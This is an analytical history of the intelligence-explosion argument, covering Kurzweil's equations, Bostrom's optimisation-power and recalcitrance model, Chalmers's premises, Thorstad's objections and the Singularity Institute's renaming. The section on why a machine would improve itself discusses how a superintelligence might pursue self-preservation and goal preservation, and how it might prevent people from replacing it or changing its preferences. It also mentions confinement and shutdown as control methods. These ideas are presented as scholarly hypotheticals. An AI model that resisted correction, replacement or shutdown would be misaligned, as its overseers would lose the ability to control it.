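Kurzweil's law is a different idea from Good's, though both include machines that design better machines. Good argued that a single machine, if it was clever enough, would set off an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil thinks that evolution, and then technology, have been speeding up all along, because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. In his view, machines that design machines will continue this old trend after people have become too slow to do so, whereas Good expected them to start something new.

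### How Good got into Kurzweil's books

Kurzweil made his name with machines that read print and recognise speech. He began studying technology trends because he thought most inventions fail by arriving at the wrong time. His first book, from the late 1980s, ended with machines overtaking people, and he found it hard to see beyond that point. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning nobody could tell its written conversation from a person's. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press article, credits this best-seller with reviving a "long-languishing debate" about machine intelligence.

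Kurzweil seems to have first mentioned Good in 2001. In February of that year, his website republished Vinge's 1993 essay, including Good's famous paragraph, as *What is the Singularity?* *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) mentions Good in one sentence of a short history of the word "singularity", crediting him with the idea of an explosion that results from intelligent machines "designing their next generation without human intervention". Kurzweil probably found Good in Vinge's essay. Good's paragraph doesn't contain the word "singularity", but the essay quotes von Neumann on the singularity and then Good, and Kurzweil discusses them in the same order.

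Good is more prominent in the book that followed, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which uses his famous paragraph as an epigraph, next to a longer passage from Vinge. Kurzweil puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", omitting Good's proviso that the machine be docile. The copy of Vinge's essay on Kurzweil's own website included the proviso. For the chapter on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil chose an epigraph from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity".

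Kurzweil comes closest to using Good's argument in an imaginary conversation at the end of the first chapter. Charles Darwin says that once machines are more intelligent than people, they should be able to design their own next generation. A woman from 2004 replies that machines already help to design machines, and Darwin answers that people still guide them. When the machine-breaker Ned Ludd calls this a "precarious runaway phenomenon", Darwin says, "Basically, that's what evolution is." Kurzweil is joking, but he does think that Good's explosion is the next stage of evolution and needs no separate theory.

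### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model of the law has three variables:

- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- *V* is the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys.
- *t* is time.

He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

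d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*

This is ordinary exponential growth, both for knowledge and for computing power.

Kurzweil thought the historical data showed something faster, so he added the resources that people spend on computing, *N*, which also grow exponentially:

*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, and the solution is:

*W* = *W*₀ exp[ (*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1) ]

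Kurzweil calls the growth of knowledge double exponential because the percentage by which it grows each year is itself growing exponentially.

The last step in the 2001 essay is wrong. Its final formula simplifies to an exponential of *t*², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year rather than the same percentage. Kurzweil corrected this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

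The model closely resembles one that Moravec published on the web two years before the essay. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also used *W* for "world knowledge" and *V* for computing power. Kurzweil thanks Moravec in the 2005 book as one of its expert readers, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

Moravec tried several relations between *W* and *V*. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the power of computers. One engineer might halve the calculation that a task needs, while another doubles the number of circuits that fit in a given space. If computers then do the research, their power becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec thought this assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But when he weakened it considerably, their power still became infinite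 in a finite time. The infinity disappeared only when he made computing power proportional to knowledge, which is the assumption Kurzweil chose and called conservative.

Moravec then got the infinity back by letting the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge as well. In Kurzweil's equations the resources also grow, but *N* depends only on the date. The equations therefore leave out part of the feedback he describes in words, which is that people put more resources into a technology because it has become more effective. If he is right about that, *N* should depend on *V*, and even a weak dependence would make computing power infinite on a definite date.

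Kurzweil considers this kind of growth in the appendix, where he notes that if knowledge grows in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1, it becomes infinite at a particular time. He rejects this because the data fit a double exponential, and because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with limited matter and energy. The second reason doesn't favour his own equation, though, because a double exponential also passes every finite limit, only later.

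### Comparing the growth rates

One equation covers most of these cases:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

*I* is capability, *k* sets the initial speed, and *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. The equation is only a tool for comparing the two ideas. Good wrote no equation for the intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil considered and rejected a version with *p* above 1.

Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year.

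- If *p* is 1, *I* is e^(0.1*t*). It doubles about every seven years for ever.
- If *p* is 2, *I* is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). It reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, 100 after 9.9 and infinity after ten.
- If *p* is ½, *I* is (1 + 0.05*t*)². It never stops growing, but the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7.

Kurzweil's double exponential has *p* equal to 1 and a *k* that rises over time, by about 5 per cent a year in the table.

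| | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = ½ | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 12 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 148 |
| *p* = 1, rising *k* | 1.8 | 3.1 | 31 | about 5 billion |
| *p* = 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite since year 10 | infinite since year 10 |

After five years the four cases are still so close together that someone with slightly noisy measurements could easily confuse them, but after fifty years they are far apart. This is a general problem with forecasting an explosion by fitting a curve to past data.

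Good's paragraph fits every row, since in all of them capable machines produce more capable ones. When he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, he must have been assuming that *p* is not much below 1, which restates the premise he left out. Solomonoff's equations behave like *p* = 2 once machines do most of the work, and so does Yudkowsky's doubling series. Kurzweil is more cautious about the mathematics than either. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", and that the change would look like a sudden break only to people with our present limitations.

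### One machine or a whole civilisation

Good's argument requires one machine that crosses a threshold, whether people build it through steady progress or a single stroke of genius after decades of failure. Kurzweil's argument depends on steady progress. He expects intelligent machines to come from "millions of small advances", each of which makes somebody money. At his speech recognition company, every slightly more intelligent version of the software sold better than the one before. The previous version was worth perhaps a quarter as much as the new one, and he couldn't give away the version before that.

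One idea can therefore be wrong without the other being wrong. If computers stopped improving tomorrow, Kurzweil's forecasts would fail, but Good's argument would be unaffected, because it only concerns what would happen if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. If somebody did build one and it could not improve on its own design, Good would be wrong. Kurzweil's curves would still be right up to that point, though he would need something else to continue them.

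Kurzweil does rely on self-improving machines to keep progress accelerating. Critics had objected that the acceleration can't continue because people would eventually be unable to keep up. Kurzweil agrees that unaided people couldn't, but he answers that machines will by then be improving their own designs, faster and faster, which is "exactly what is predicted" by his formula for the acceleration of technology. However, the formula describes a trend that people have produced so far. It can't show that machines will take over the work on time, or that they will continue at roughly the old pace. Good's argument is about this handover, so Kurzweil needs it more than his brief references to Good suggest.

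Kurzweil also has his own reasons for thinking that machines will pass human level as soon as they reach it. He expects them to be faster than people, remember perfectly and share what they learn. For example, his company spent years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and then anyone could load the result onto another computer in seconds. Solomonoff had also relied on copying, but Good did not.

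A trend has dates, and Kurzweil gives plenty of them. He expects a computer to match human intelligence by 2029 and puts the singularity in 2045. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near* he explains that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The arithmetic is probably as follows:

1. He estimates that simulating what a human brain does takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶.
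2. According to the appendix, $1,000 will buy that much computing in about 2049.
3. The world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
4. A year's spending would then buy as much computing as a billion human races.

The date is off by a few years, which hardly matters. The more important problem is that the conclusion is about intelligence, when every step leading to it is about computing power.

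Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity. Good gives no timetable, but "explosion" suggests something quicker, and in 1998 Yudkowsky allowed a year at most. Kurzweil's gap is longer because he is waiting for the total amount of machine intelligence to grow, and because his singularity also changes people. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he defines it as the time when we merge with AI and multiply our mental powers by millions. He expects the merger to begin in the 2030s, when the outer layers of the brain will be linked to computers elsewhere, making AI "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor.

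Good expected the machine to leave "the intelligence of man" far behind. Kurzweil quoted that sentence at the start of his discussion but believed nearly the opposite. Part of their disagreement is about what to call human. Kurzweil estimates that even before 2045, the artificial part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and he writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". If a system left every unmodified person far behind, Good would call it a machine and Kurzweil would call it human, but neither label settles whether it would treat unmodified people well.

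### How good are the curves?

Kurzweil's main evidence is the price of computing in the twentieth century. He took 49 well-known calculators and computers and worked out how many calculations per second each provided for $1,000. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

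This gives 10⁻⁵ for 1900, or about one calculation a day, and about 2.5 billion for 2000.

The machines use five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil's example of a relay machine is Robinson, at Bletchley Park, which he says Turing used against Enigma. Newman's section actually used Robinson, against the teleprinter cipher. Good worked in that section and probably used the machine himself.

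Critics can object to the choice of data in such curves, and even more so in Kurzweil's other main chart, which shows major events in biology and technology, from the origin of life to the personal computer, arriving at shorter and shorter intervals. He replies that his own selection makes no difference, because he combined fifteen lists of important events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, and they showed the same acceleration.

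The reply shows that Kurzweil didn't rig the list, but all fifteen lists could share a bias, since modern writers know far more about the last two centuries than about any two centuries of the Stone Age, and care more about them. The chart plots the gap after each event against how long ago the event happened, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. On such a line, each gap is about the same fraction of the time from the event to the present. If the fraction is a half, there are events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with the gaps shrinking as they approach the date the chart is drawn. A scholar with similar lists in 1800 might well have found history converging on 1800.

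The price of computing is much better evidence, because it can be measured without anyone deciding which events were important. The usual objection here is that exponential growth always ends, as it did when rabbits in Australia ran short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens out. He answers that a new technology has always taken over when the old one approached its limit, and that this had happened at least four times in computing. He doesn't expect the physical limits on computation to matter before the end of this century.

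Computing has already moved from one technology to the next four times, which makes a fifth move reasonable to expect but doesn't guarantee that it will come on time. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next. In 2024 he still described the replacement of transistors as something in the future.

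The most serious objection is that a computer as powerful as a brain isn't intelligent without the right program, and the 49 machines provide no evidence about when anyone will write it. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". His preferred solution was to copy the brain's design. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially too, and predicted that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection from close up.

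He also argued that the brain's design couldn't be very complicated. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, or perhaps a hundred million without its repetitions, which was about the size of Microsoft Word. This is a good argument that a compact description of a newborn brain exists, but a weaker one that people will soon understand the brain. A genome only works inside a living cell, and even a short description can be extremely hard to understand without knowing how the cell uses it.

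In 2001 Kurzweil also mentioned a method that now looks much more important than brain scanning. He wrote that people could train large neural networks to understand language, and that computers would be reading on their own by the second decade of the century. They could then read "all of the world's literature". Today's language models learn in roughly this way, without a brain scan. Kurzweil was right that the software would come, but he expected it to come mainly from scanning the brain.

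### Where the forecasts stand

Kurzweil has not changed his main dates. In 2024 he still expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come in about 2045, and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the first date, and considers their version of the test much harder than the usual ones. He also pointed out that a program will have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since one that solved every mathematical problem instantly would obviously not be human.

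Some of Kurzweil's other forecasts can now be checked. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match the human brain's computing capacity, which he then estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. The fastest ones reached that level about two or three years late. In 2005 he expected people to have a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades, and neuroscientists are still far from having one.

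Kurzweil derives much of his argument from the growth in computing per dollar, which has been slower than his formula implied. He wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. The formula he had fitted to the twentieth century gives a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times more. The comparison is a little rough, because his newer chart tracks the best value available at each date and not the original 49 machines. But his own summary shows the same slowdown. In 2005 he said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and in 2024 that computing per dollar was doubling about every sixteen months.

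So the price of computing has continued to fall exponentially, but the second exponential, the growth in the growth rate, seems to have stopped. Kurzweil, however, writes that progress "has continued to accelerate in defiance of the doubters", while describing the line on his new chart as roughly straight, which on a logarithmic scale means steady exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that his 49 machines did not give a straight line.

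The slowdown doesn't necessarily invalidate his dates. At the newer rate, a twentyfold shortfall means a delay of about six years. Large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would also have a limited effect. If a full simulation needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second rather than 10¹⁶, a possibility he mentions in the appendix, his original formula puts brain-level computing for $1,000 in about 2031 instead of 2023.

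The second date, 2045, depends more on the rate. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, it will double twelve times between 2029 and 2045, an increase of about 4,000 times. But Kurzweil expects our minds to grow by a factor of many millions by 2045. The rest of that growth would have to come from much higher spending or much better software, perhaps written by the self-improving AI that he expects in the 2030s.

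## How did Bostrom and other philosophers rebuild Good's argument?

Good's 1965 argument depends on machines continuing to find large improvements, and he gave no reason to think they would. Philosophers have done much of the later work on this gap. David Chalmers turned the argument into numbered premises in 2010. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, rebuilt it around the question of how hard each further improvement would be. He had been writing about the idea since 1997, at first without mentioning Good.

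### How Bostrom came to Good

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) began with hardware, as Moravec had. He estimated that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure, which was Moravec's, between 2004 and 2008, and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He thought that once AIs reached human level, they would help to build better AIs, which would help to build better ones still. This is Good's loop, but Good's name doesn't appear in the text. Bostrom relied on this loop less than Good did, because he thought a human-level AI would get smarter even if nobody changed its program. New chips would double its speed every eighteen months, so after four and a half years it would think eight times as fast.

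Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom used Good's most famous phrase without crediting him: "Superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make." The reference list omits Good but includes Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good's line.

By then Bostrom also expected a much faster change. He thought the step from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days, because reaching human level looked much harder than going on from there. Good had guessed much the same, and neither gave much of an argument for it. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence could go on to improve its own source code. This idea resembles Yudkowsky's seed AI, and the paper cites Yudkowsky, though on other points.

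Bostrom finally named Good in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), crediting him with having "first clearly stated" the hypothesis in 1965, though Good had already published it in 1959. Bostrom placed Good's paragraph between Ulam's recollection of von Neumann and Vinge's forecast. Vinge's essay discusses von Neumann and Good in the same order, so it is the most likely place for Bostrom to have found them. He may have known Good's name earlier, since he contributed to Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, and Hanson had listed Good among the invitees.

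In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) was more careful about who had the idea first. He wrote that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects of this scenario", and quoted Good's whole paragraph, including the proviso that he himself had cut in 2005. He gave up the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses.

Bostrom also put little weight on growth curves, though he did report Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. But he thought there were stronger reasons to take superintelligence seriously.

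### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers takes Good's argument apart and starts it earlier, before anyone has built a machine as clever as a person. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
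2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" can mean centuries. These qualifications make the argument much more cautious than Good's, which used the word "unquestionably".

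Chalmers gives two reasons for the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be intelligent. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it deliberately. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because human intelligence may have evolved only through great luck, and only a species that had that luck would be around to make the argument.

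The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Having children isn't extendible, because parents who repeat the process just get another child with human-level intelligence. Better programming or more computing power might go beyond that level, so Chalmers's distinction answers Bowden's objection better than Good's guess about costs did. Brain emulation may not be extendible, since engineers who copied a brain without understanding it could run the copy faster but might have no idea how to make it cleverer.

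The amplification premise expresses Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If human designers build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on until the result is AI++. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, each improvement could be smaller than the last until progress stopped.

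Chalmers thought the thesis was plausible because small differences between people can make large differences to what they design. Turing was not enormously more intelligent than other mathematicians, but he helped to invent the computer. This example is less convincing than it seems, because many people were working towards computers in the 1930s and 1940s, and whoever invents something first gets the credit. It also doesn't show that somebody slightly cleverer than Turing would find the next invention as easy.

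Chalmers wrote that denying the proportionality thesis, a premise Good left out in 1965, was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. A journal then published 26 responses to his paper, and in his reply he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had focused on the thesis.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's version doesn't require improvements to be proportionate. He divides the pace of progress into two parts, which *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on his book, set out as an equation:

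rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain in intelligence takes. The equation is true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides equal. The substantive claims are about how the two quantities will change.

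Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort that goes into making a machine more intelligent, to rise in two stages. When a machine reaches human level, it will attract money and researchers. Later it may reach what he calls the crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, optimisation power also rises as the system becomes more intelligent.

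Whether this becomes an explosion depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a human-level machine has intelligence *I* = 1 and contributes 1 unit of effort to its own improvement, while people contribute 9. The machine's effort grows in step with its intelligence, so the total is 9 + *I*, and the crossover comes when *I* is 9. If recalcitrance is *R*, then:

d*I*/d*t* = (9 + *I*)/*R*

If *R* starts at 20, the machine at first gains half a unit a year. *R* could then stay at 20, fall as the machine improves (*R* = 20/*I*), or rise (*R* = 20*I*).

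| Recalcitrance | Years to crossover | Years to 100 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Stays the same | 12 | 48 |
| Rises | 54 | about 1,550 |

When recalcitrance falls, the machine gains as much in the sixteen months after the crossover as it would in decades otherwise, and the equation reaches infinity after 5.1 years. When recalcitrance rises, recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. The machine still passes the crossover and does most of the work of improving itself, but progress slows from half a unit a year towards a twentieth of a unit, because the difficulty grows about as fast as the effort.

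Recalcitrance rises when people try to improve their minds through diet. Correcting a serious deficiency can help a child a great deal, but extra vitamins do almost nothing for someone already well fed. Bostrom's best example of low recalcitrance is reading. People have already written down most of what they know, so an AI that had just become able to understand it all could become much more capable by quickly reading the internet.

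A commenter in the reading group asked why such an AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models did learn from enormous amounts of text while they were still far below human level at most tasks, so they used up much of this easy gain early. The commenter made a similar point about hardware. A project can buy more computers if it has been using only a few, but one that found computers cheap and helpful would probably have bought them already.

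Bostrom distinguished three speeds for the transition, or "takeoff", from human-level machines to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. The researchers in the combined surveys he reported were less confident. The typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

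The reading group's organiser didn't find the case for speed convincing either, and thought its weakest point came before the crossover. The notes illustrate how far away a crossover might be with an example in which Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5 per cent of the working day, this saves them 0.05 per cent of their working time. The next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. The gain would get close to 10 per cent only if Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees did.

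More effort may not even help much. The same notes compare government spending on renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, with several measures of how good the technology was. Some of these measures improved at an almost constant rate throughout. This is one quick comparison, and research can take years to produce results, but it suggests that a surge in funding after human-level AI might speed up progress less than Bostrom expected.

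### Why would the machine improve itself?

Good's paragraph claims only that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Bostrom explains why it probably would. He argues that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, but that a few intermediate aims are useful for nearly all goals. A machine whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to make paperclips will both do better if they survive, acquire resources and become more intelligent, so either would have a reason to improve itself even if nobody had made that one of its goals.

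Another of these aims is to keep one's present goals, so a machine that wants paperclips has a reason not to build a cleverer successor that might want something else. Good's egotistical machine was afraid of losing its job, but Bostrom's might refuse to build a successor because it couldn't be sure that the successor would pursue the same goal. Until the machine knew how to pass on its goals, a problem much like the one its builders face, it would have to choose between improving slowly and risking a successor with different goals.

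Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the question of how people could control what a superintelligence would do. Some of the methods he considers limit what the machine can do, for example by confining it or shutting it down when it does something suspicious. Others influence its goals. He thought people would get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. A fast takeoff would leave less time to notice a mistake, so the estimate of recalcitrance matters a great deal to the rest of the book.

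Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, thought it substantially raised the standard for writing about long-term risks from AI. Until then the subject had appeared mostly in conference papers, edited collections and journalistic books such as Barrat's.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2022) later challenged the premise whose neglect had disappointed Chalmers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the hypothesis depends on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom defends them adequately. He criticizes a strong version of the hypothesis, which requires that the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this growth cause a discontinuity in human history. Under this version, self-improving machines would quickly become orders of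 magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

One of his objections is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each further advance takes more work. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that the research effort behind the doubling of chip density had grown eighteenfold since the early 1970s. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance had been rising for more than forty years.

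But the same figures can support a reply. If density doubled about every two years, it doubled roughly 21 times in that period, and each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Yudkowsky's doubling series stops accelerating only if that increase is at least 100 per cent, far more than it was for chips.

The reply assumes that doubling the density of a chip doubles the speed of AI research, and Thorstad has good reason to doubt this. Faster hardware often brings much smaller gains in ability. Vinge half-seriously proposed a law that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 points to its rating, a thousandfold increase in speed adds only 600 points, which looks like severely diminishing returns.

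However, the same improvement is steady when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in odds. Under the usual rating formula, each 60-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.4, so ten doublings multiply them by more than thirty. Thorstad's "orders of magnitude" and Chalmers's "proportionate" have no definite meaning until somebody defines a unit of intelligence. A better test is what the machine can do, such as how long it takes to design a successor that does the same work at half the cost.

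Thorstad also objects that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If researchers spend 70 per cent of a project thinking and writing code and 30 per cent waiting for experiments, a machine that does the thinking and coding instantly would finish the project only 3.3 times faster. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made much the same criticism of Bostrom, arguing that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much when slower processes hold it up.

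The best reply is that a sufficiently clever researcher would arrange the work differently. It could learn more from each experiment, run small experiments in place of large ones and drop those that were unlikely to succeed. This would shrink the 30 per cent but probably not eliminate it. Any fixed limit, however small, rules out the infinities in the equations, though change could still come too fast for governments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if well-behaved superintelligence eventually solved many problems, some would arrive before the superintelligence, and institutions would have to deal with them far faster than they were designed to.

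Thorstad's third complaint is that Bostrom and Chalmers give too little evidence for sustained accelerating growth. Such growth is rare and usually runs into a limit, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, but they mostly offer reasons why it could happen. This seems right as a criticism of Good's "unquestionably". It is less damaging to Chalmers, who allows a timescale of centuries and lists ways the process could fail, and to Bostrom, who admits that many points in his book are probably wrong.

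Defenders can also reply that the growth wouldn't have to last long. Ten doublings would make a machine about a thousand times better at research, and many technologies have doubled more times than that before slowing down. But those technologies started with plenty of room for improvement. Nobody knows how much room a human-level AI would have, and Bostrom's reading example shows how easily people can count on a gain that researchers will already have used.

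Evidence from AI research could help settle the argument, but AI could do a large share of the work without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI takes over half of a laboratory's work at no cost, and the researchers spend all their time on the other half. The laboratory now gets twice as much done. If nothing else changes, it continues at that pace. An explosion would require the extra output to make the next speed-up come sooner, and the one after it sooner still.

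## Why did the Singularity Institute return to the phrase "intelligence explosion"?

The Singularity Institute returned to Good's phrase mainly because Kurzweil's best-sellers had changed what most people understood by "singularity". By 2012 its staff had found that researchers who heard the word expected them to defend Kurzweil's curves. They didn't want to, and "intelligence explosion" described the argument they wanted to make. They never put the phrase in the organisation's name. In January 2013 they chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI), which doesn't imply that an intelligence explosion will happen.

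### From a goal to a danger

In 2000 the institute's founders hoped to cause the singularity themselves, by building a seed AI, so the name described the plan.

By 2012 the staff were writing about smarter-than-human AI mostly as a threat. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) they claimed to have argued since 2000 that self-improving AI endangers the survival of humanity. That claim doesn't quite fit the early years, because Yudkowsky didn't treat an AI's goals as a separate problem until about 2001. Someone who knew only the institute's name could still reasonably assume that it favoured a singularity.

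The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, from 2006 to 2012. According to Timelines Wiki, it attracted prominent thinkers and members of the public interested in AI and futurism. Kurzweil spoke at the first Summit, at Stanford University. The conference made the word "singularity" better known, but the speakers didn't all mean the same thing by it.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky tried to separate the meanings in an essay called "Three Major Singularity Schools", which appeared on the institute's blog, now hosted by MIRI (2007), on 30 September. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a strong claim that goes further:

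| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind as clever as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
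| Intelligence explosion | Minds cleverer than any human's could use their intelligence to make themselves cleverer still. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. |

He listed Kurzweil as an advocate of the first school, Vinge of the second, and Good and himself of the third.

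Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Such a forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would speed up once it depended on transistors instead of human neurons.

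The second conflict can be enormous. Suppose such an AI arrives in 2045 and research then runs a million times faster, the speed advantage Good expected computers to have over the brain. If nothing else slowed the machines down, they would make the remaining 54 years of progress on the forecaster's curve in about half an hour.

Yudkowsky didn't spell out the conflict between the other two schools. The strong explosion claim is a prediction about what happens after machines become cleverer than people. If that future were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know that intelligence would keep rising until it reached superintelligence.

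The strong event horizon claim is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level, but even a weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge had also retreated from this claim by the time Yudkowsky credited him with it. He belonged partly to the third school, since his 1993 essay predicted a runaway.

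The strong explosion claim repeats Yudkowsky's 1998 condition for self-sustaining improvement and adds a comparison to nuclear fission. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.99 others, the first one produces about a hundred in all and the process stops. If the average is 1.01, the thousandth round alone produces about 21,000. Nobody can estimate the average to within 2 per cent, so this formulation is clear but doesn't help much in deciding whether the claim is true.

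Good's term also fits Yudkowsky's argument a little loosely. Good's famous paragraph is only about machines, and it doesn't mention transistor speeds or physical limits. Yudkowsky widened the core of the argument to include intelligence amplification. His main example of the feedback is people with brain–computer interfaces who use their improved minds to design better interfaces. He also made the strong version more specific than anything Good wrote in 1965.

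Yudkowsky rejected some other definitions because nothing followed from them. The Extropians' old FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what would make that moment interesting apart from its definition. A popular fourth meaning annoyed him more. He called it "Apocalyptism", the idea that some nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" to happen, and blamed it on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article.

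Yudkowsky preferred the third school, but he wrote that the event horizon was the original meaning of "singularity" and that Vinge had coined the word. Ulam had used it before Vinge, but Yudkowsky was right about what Vinge first meant by it.

### From chapter title to book title

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, did more than anyone else to change its wording. He first came across the idea of an intelligence explosion around mid-2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. The *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a planned guide to Friendly AI that was probably his work, keeps Yudkowsky's three meanings but reverses their order, putting the intelligence explosion first and accelerating change last.

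Muehlhauser, who posted on LessWrong as "lukeprog", put Good's phrase in the title of *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* in December 2011. He slipped back into "the singularity" when he cited Chalmers, and a reader commented on the mixture. The slip was easy to make because Chalmers had called his 2010 paper *The Singularity* and began it by explaining that the intelligence explosion was now often known by that name. Philosophers looking for discussion of Good's argument at that time would probably have searched for "singularity", Vinge's word.

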